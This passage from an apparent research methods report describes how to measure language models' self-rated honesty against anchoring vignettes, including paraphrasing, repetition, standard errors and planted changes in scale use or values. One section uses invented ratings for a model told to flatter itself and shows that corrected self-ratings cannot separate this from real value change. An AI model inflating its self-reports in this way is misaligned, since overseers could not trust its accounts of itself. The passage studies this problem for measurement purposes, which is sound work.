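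All respondents would answer the same question about themselves and each character, on a scale with its end points labeled in words. Each question to a model should start a new conversation, as in Contreras's study. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues instead entered 90 short descriptions of wrongful acts one after another in the same chat, so earlier ratings could have influenced later ones. People will remember the characters they have already rated, so part of the human sample should rate only one character or only themselves.

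Wording affects models' ratings more than their choices. Huang, Qin and colleagues wrote five versions of each prompt and found that models' questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% of their average between versions, compared with 2.5% for choices in the dilemmas. Ten paraphrases per question would therefore be sensible. Johnson's benchmark, based on the World Values Survey, also averages over paraphrases and adjusts for the model's preference for particular answer labels. Half of the prompts should reverse the scale's labels but keep its numbers, as Weeber and colleagues did, so that a preference for high numbers cancels out.

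The questions also need repeating, because a model's answers can vary between runs. When Oliver and colleagues ran their 90 descriptions five times on each of six models, the reliability of a single run (where 1 means perfect agreement between runs) was 0.77 for GPT-4 but 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With seven items to rate (six sellers and the model itself), ten paraphrases, two scale directions and 20 repetitions, each model would give 7 × 10 × 2 × 20 = 2,800 answers.

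The human sample provides an estimate θⱼ of each seller's level. For model *m*, the analysis would then fit

average rating of seller *j* = *a*ₘ + *b*ₘθⱼ + *e*ₘⱼ.

Here *a* and *b* describe the model's scale use, and the corrected self-rating is (self-rating − *a*) / *b*. The remainder *e* is the interaction between model and vignette. It shows whether the model places a particular seller higher or lower than its general scale use would predict. In this invented example, people's ratings put Vera at 0, Tomas at 0.5 and Irene at 1:

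| Model | Vera | Tomas | Irene |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| R | 2 | 7 | 6 |

P and Q use the scale differently, but a straight line fits each perfectly. R gives Tomas a higher rating than Irene. No set of thresholds could produce this from the human order, so R must perceive at least one of the two differently from people. Smaller departures from the line could come from either differences in perception or unevenly spaced thresholds. As in human surveys, the test would miss a uniform shift in how honest the sellers seem.

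The order of the ratings is worth testing, but models may pass the test too easily. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) describes a task in which respondents state how strongly they would believe a claim if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of scientists agreed with it. About 48% of people lowered their belief at least once as agreement rose, but no model did. So a model that orders the sellers perfectly may simply be more consistent than people.

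The same benchmark found that no model used all the answer categories that people used in the European Social Survey. CHOPIT can't locate the threshold between two categories if one of them is always empty. Including sellers at the extremes might produce the missing answers. If they don't, the researcher has to rely on average ratings and the straight line.

Providers can also change a model during a study. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that providers made unannounced changes and that one model became unavailable partway through. Researchers should collect all the answers within a few days and repeat some vignettes at the end to check whether the ratings have changed.

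Finally, the study needs a measure of honest behaviour, and people should rate that behaviour. For responsiveness, one of Contreras's traits, models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with other models' judgements of their behaviour but only at 0.18 with people's. This difference is tentative with only 25 models, but it suggests that other models' judgements can seem to confirm a model's self-description when people's judgements would not.

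### Why 2,800 answers come from one respondent

Repeated answers from one model differ only through chance and the wording of the prompt, so one can learn little about a population from their spread. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models answer 20 times as each of 30 real employees. On the item "I don't like changes", repeated answers for the same employee had an average standard deviation of 0.21 points, compared with 0.83 across the 30 employees' own answers. In Wang's simulations, 95% of the variation within a country was random variation between runs.

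Treating the answers as separate respondents also makes the results look far too precise. Apart from errors that all paraphrases share, the variance of a model's average rating is

variance between paraphrases / number of paraphrases + variance between repetitions / total number of answers.

Suppose a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 points across paraphrases of a question and 0.3 across repetitions of the same wording. With a single wording and 1,000 repetitions, the standard error is still 0.60, because repetition doesn't reduce the error from the wording. A researcher who treated the 1,000 answers as coming from independent respondents would report 0.01. Ten wordings with ten repetitions each give a standard error of 0.19 from only 100 answers.

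The analysis can account for this. Weeber and colleagues sampled 200 answers per vignette and grouped them by vignette when calculating standard errors. Contreras gave each of the 15 runs in an analysis a weight of 1/15, so every model counted once. For conclusions about models in general, the sample size is the number of models, and even that overstates the amount of independent evidence when several models come from the same developer.

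### Planting a known difference

A researcher can give a model a known change in scale use or a known change in values and check whether the correction distinguishes the two, which would be hard to do with people. Okada and colleagues came close to this when they gave models known personalities and told them to make a good impression, but they didn't use anchoring vignettes.

To plant a change in scale use, the prompt could tell the model to rate everything two points higher than it otherwise would. To plant a change in values, it could describe a history of costly honesty without mentioning ratings. Another version could ask the model to make itself look good. Model P might then give these ratings, which are again invented:

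| Planted change | Self-rating | Vera | Irene | Corrected self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1.25 |
| Rates everything two points higher | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Cares more about honesty | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1.75 |
| Flatters itself | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1.75 |
| Cares more, and judges others more strictly | 9 | 1 | 5 | 2.00 |

The raw self-rating rises from 7 to 9 in every case. The correction rightly removes the change in scale use and keeps the change in values. But it can't distinguish a model that cares more about honesty from one that rates itself too favourably, since their ratings are identical. Only their behaviour could distinguish them, such as whether the model tells a buyer about the gearbox when it sells a car on someone's behalf.

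In the last row, the model's new values also change how it rates the sellers. If the true change is the same as in the third row, the correction exaggerates it by half, from 0.50 to 0.75. In a human survey, the lower ratings of Vera and Irene could be mistaken for a habit of scale use, but here the researcher changed only the model's values.

The size of a planted change in values is harder to know than its direction. One solution is to tell the model to answer as Tomas. Its correct answer is then the rating it gives Tomas when judging him as another person. This tests response consistency directly, much like asking people to rate a description of themselves. If Model P rates Tomas 4 but answers 5 when it plays him, response consistency is off by one point, or 0.25 on the corrected scale. Poor role-playing could also explain the gap. Huang, Qin and colleagues found that models were slightly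 worse at choosing the action that matched a value when they played someone who held it than when they only had to identify that action.

An instruction to add two points is also an easy test, because it tells the model to treat itself and the characters alike. A harder test would train the model to give high ratings to neutral things, such as the weight of books, and then check whether its ratings of itself and of the sellers rise equally. If the training raised the self-rating by two points but the sellers' ratings by only one, the corrected self-rating would be (9 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 1.50 instead of 1.25, and half of the planted error would remain.

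Training a model to rate books higher could change more than its scale use. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the behaviour changed as well. A researcher should therefore measure the model's honesty before and after training. The planted shift should also be small enough that no rating is cut off at the top of the scale. If Model P had to add four points to each rating, its self-rating would stop at 10 instead of reaching 11, Vera would get 6 and Irene 10, and the corrected self-rating would fall to 1.00 even though the model's values had not changed.
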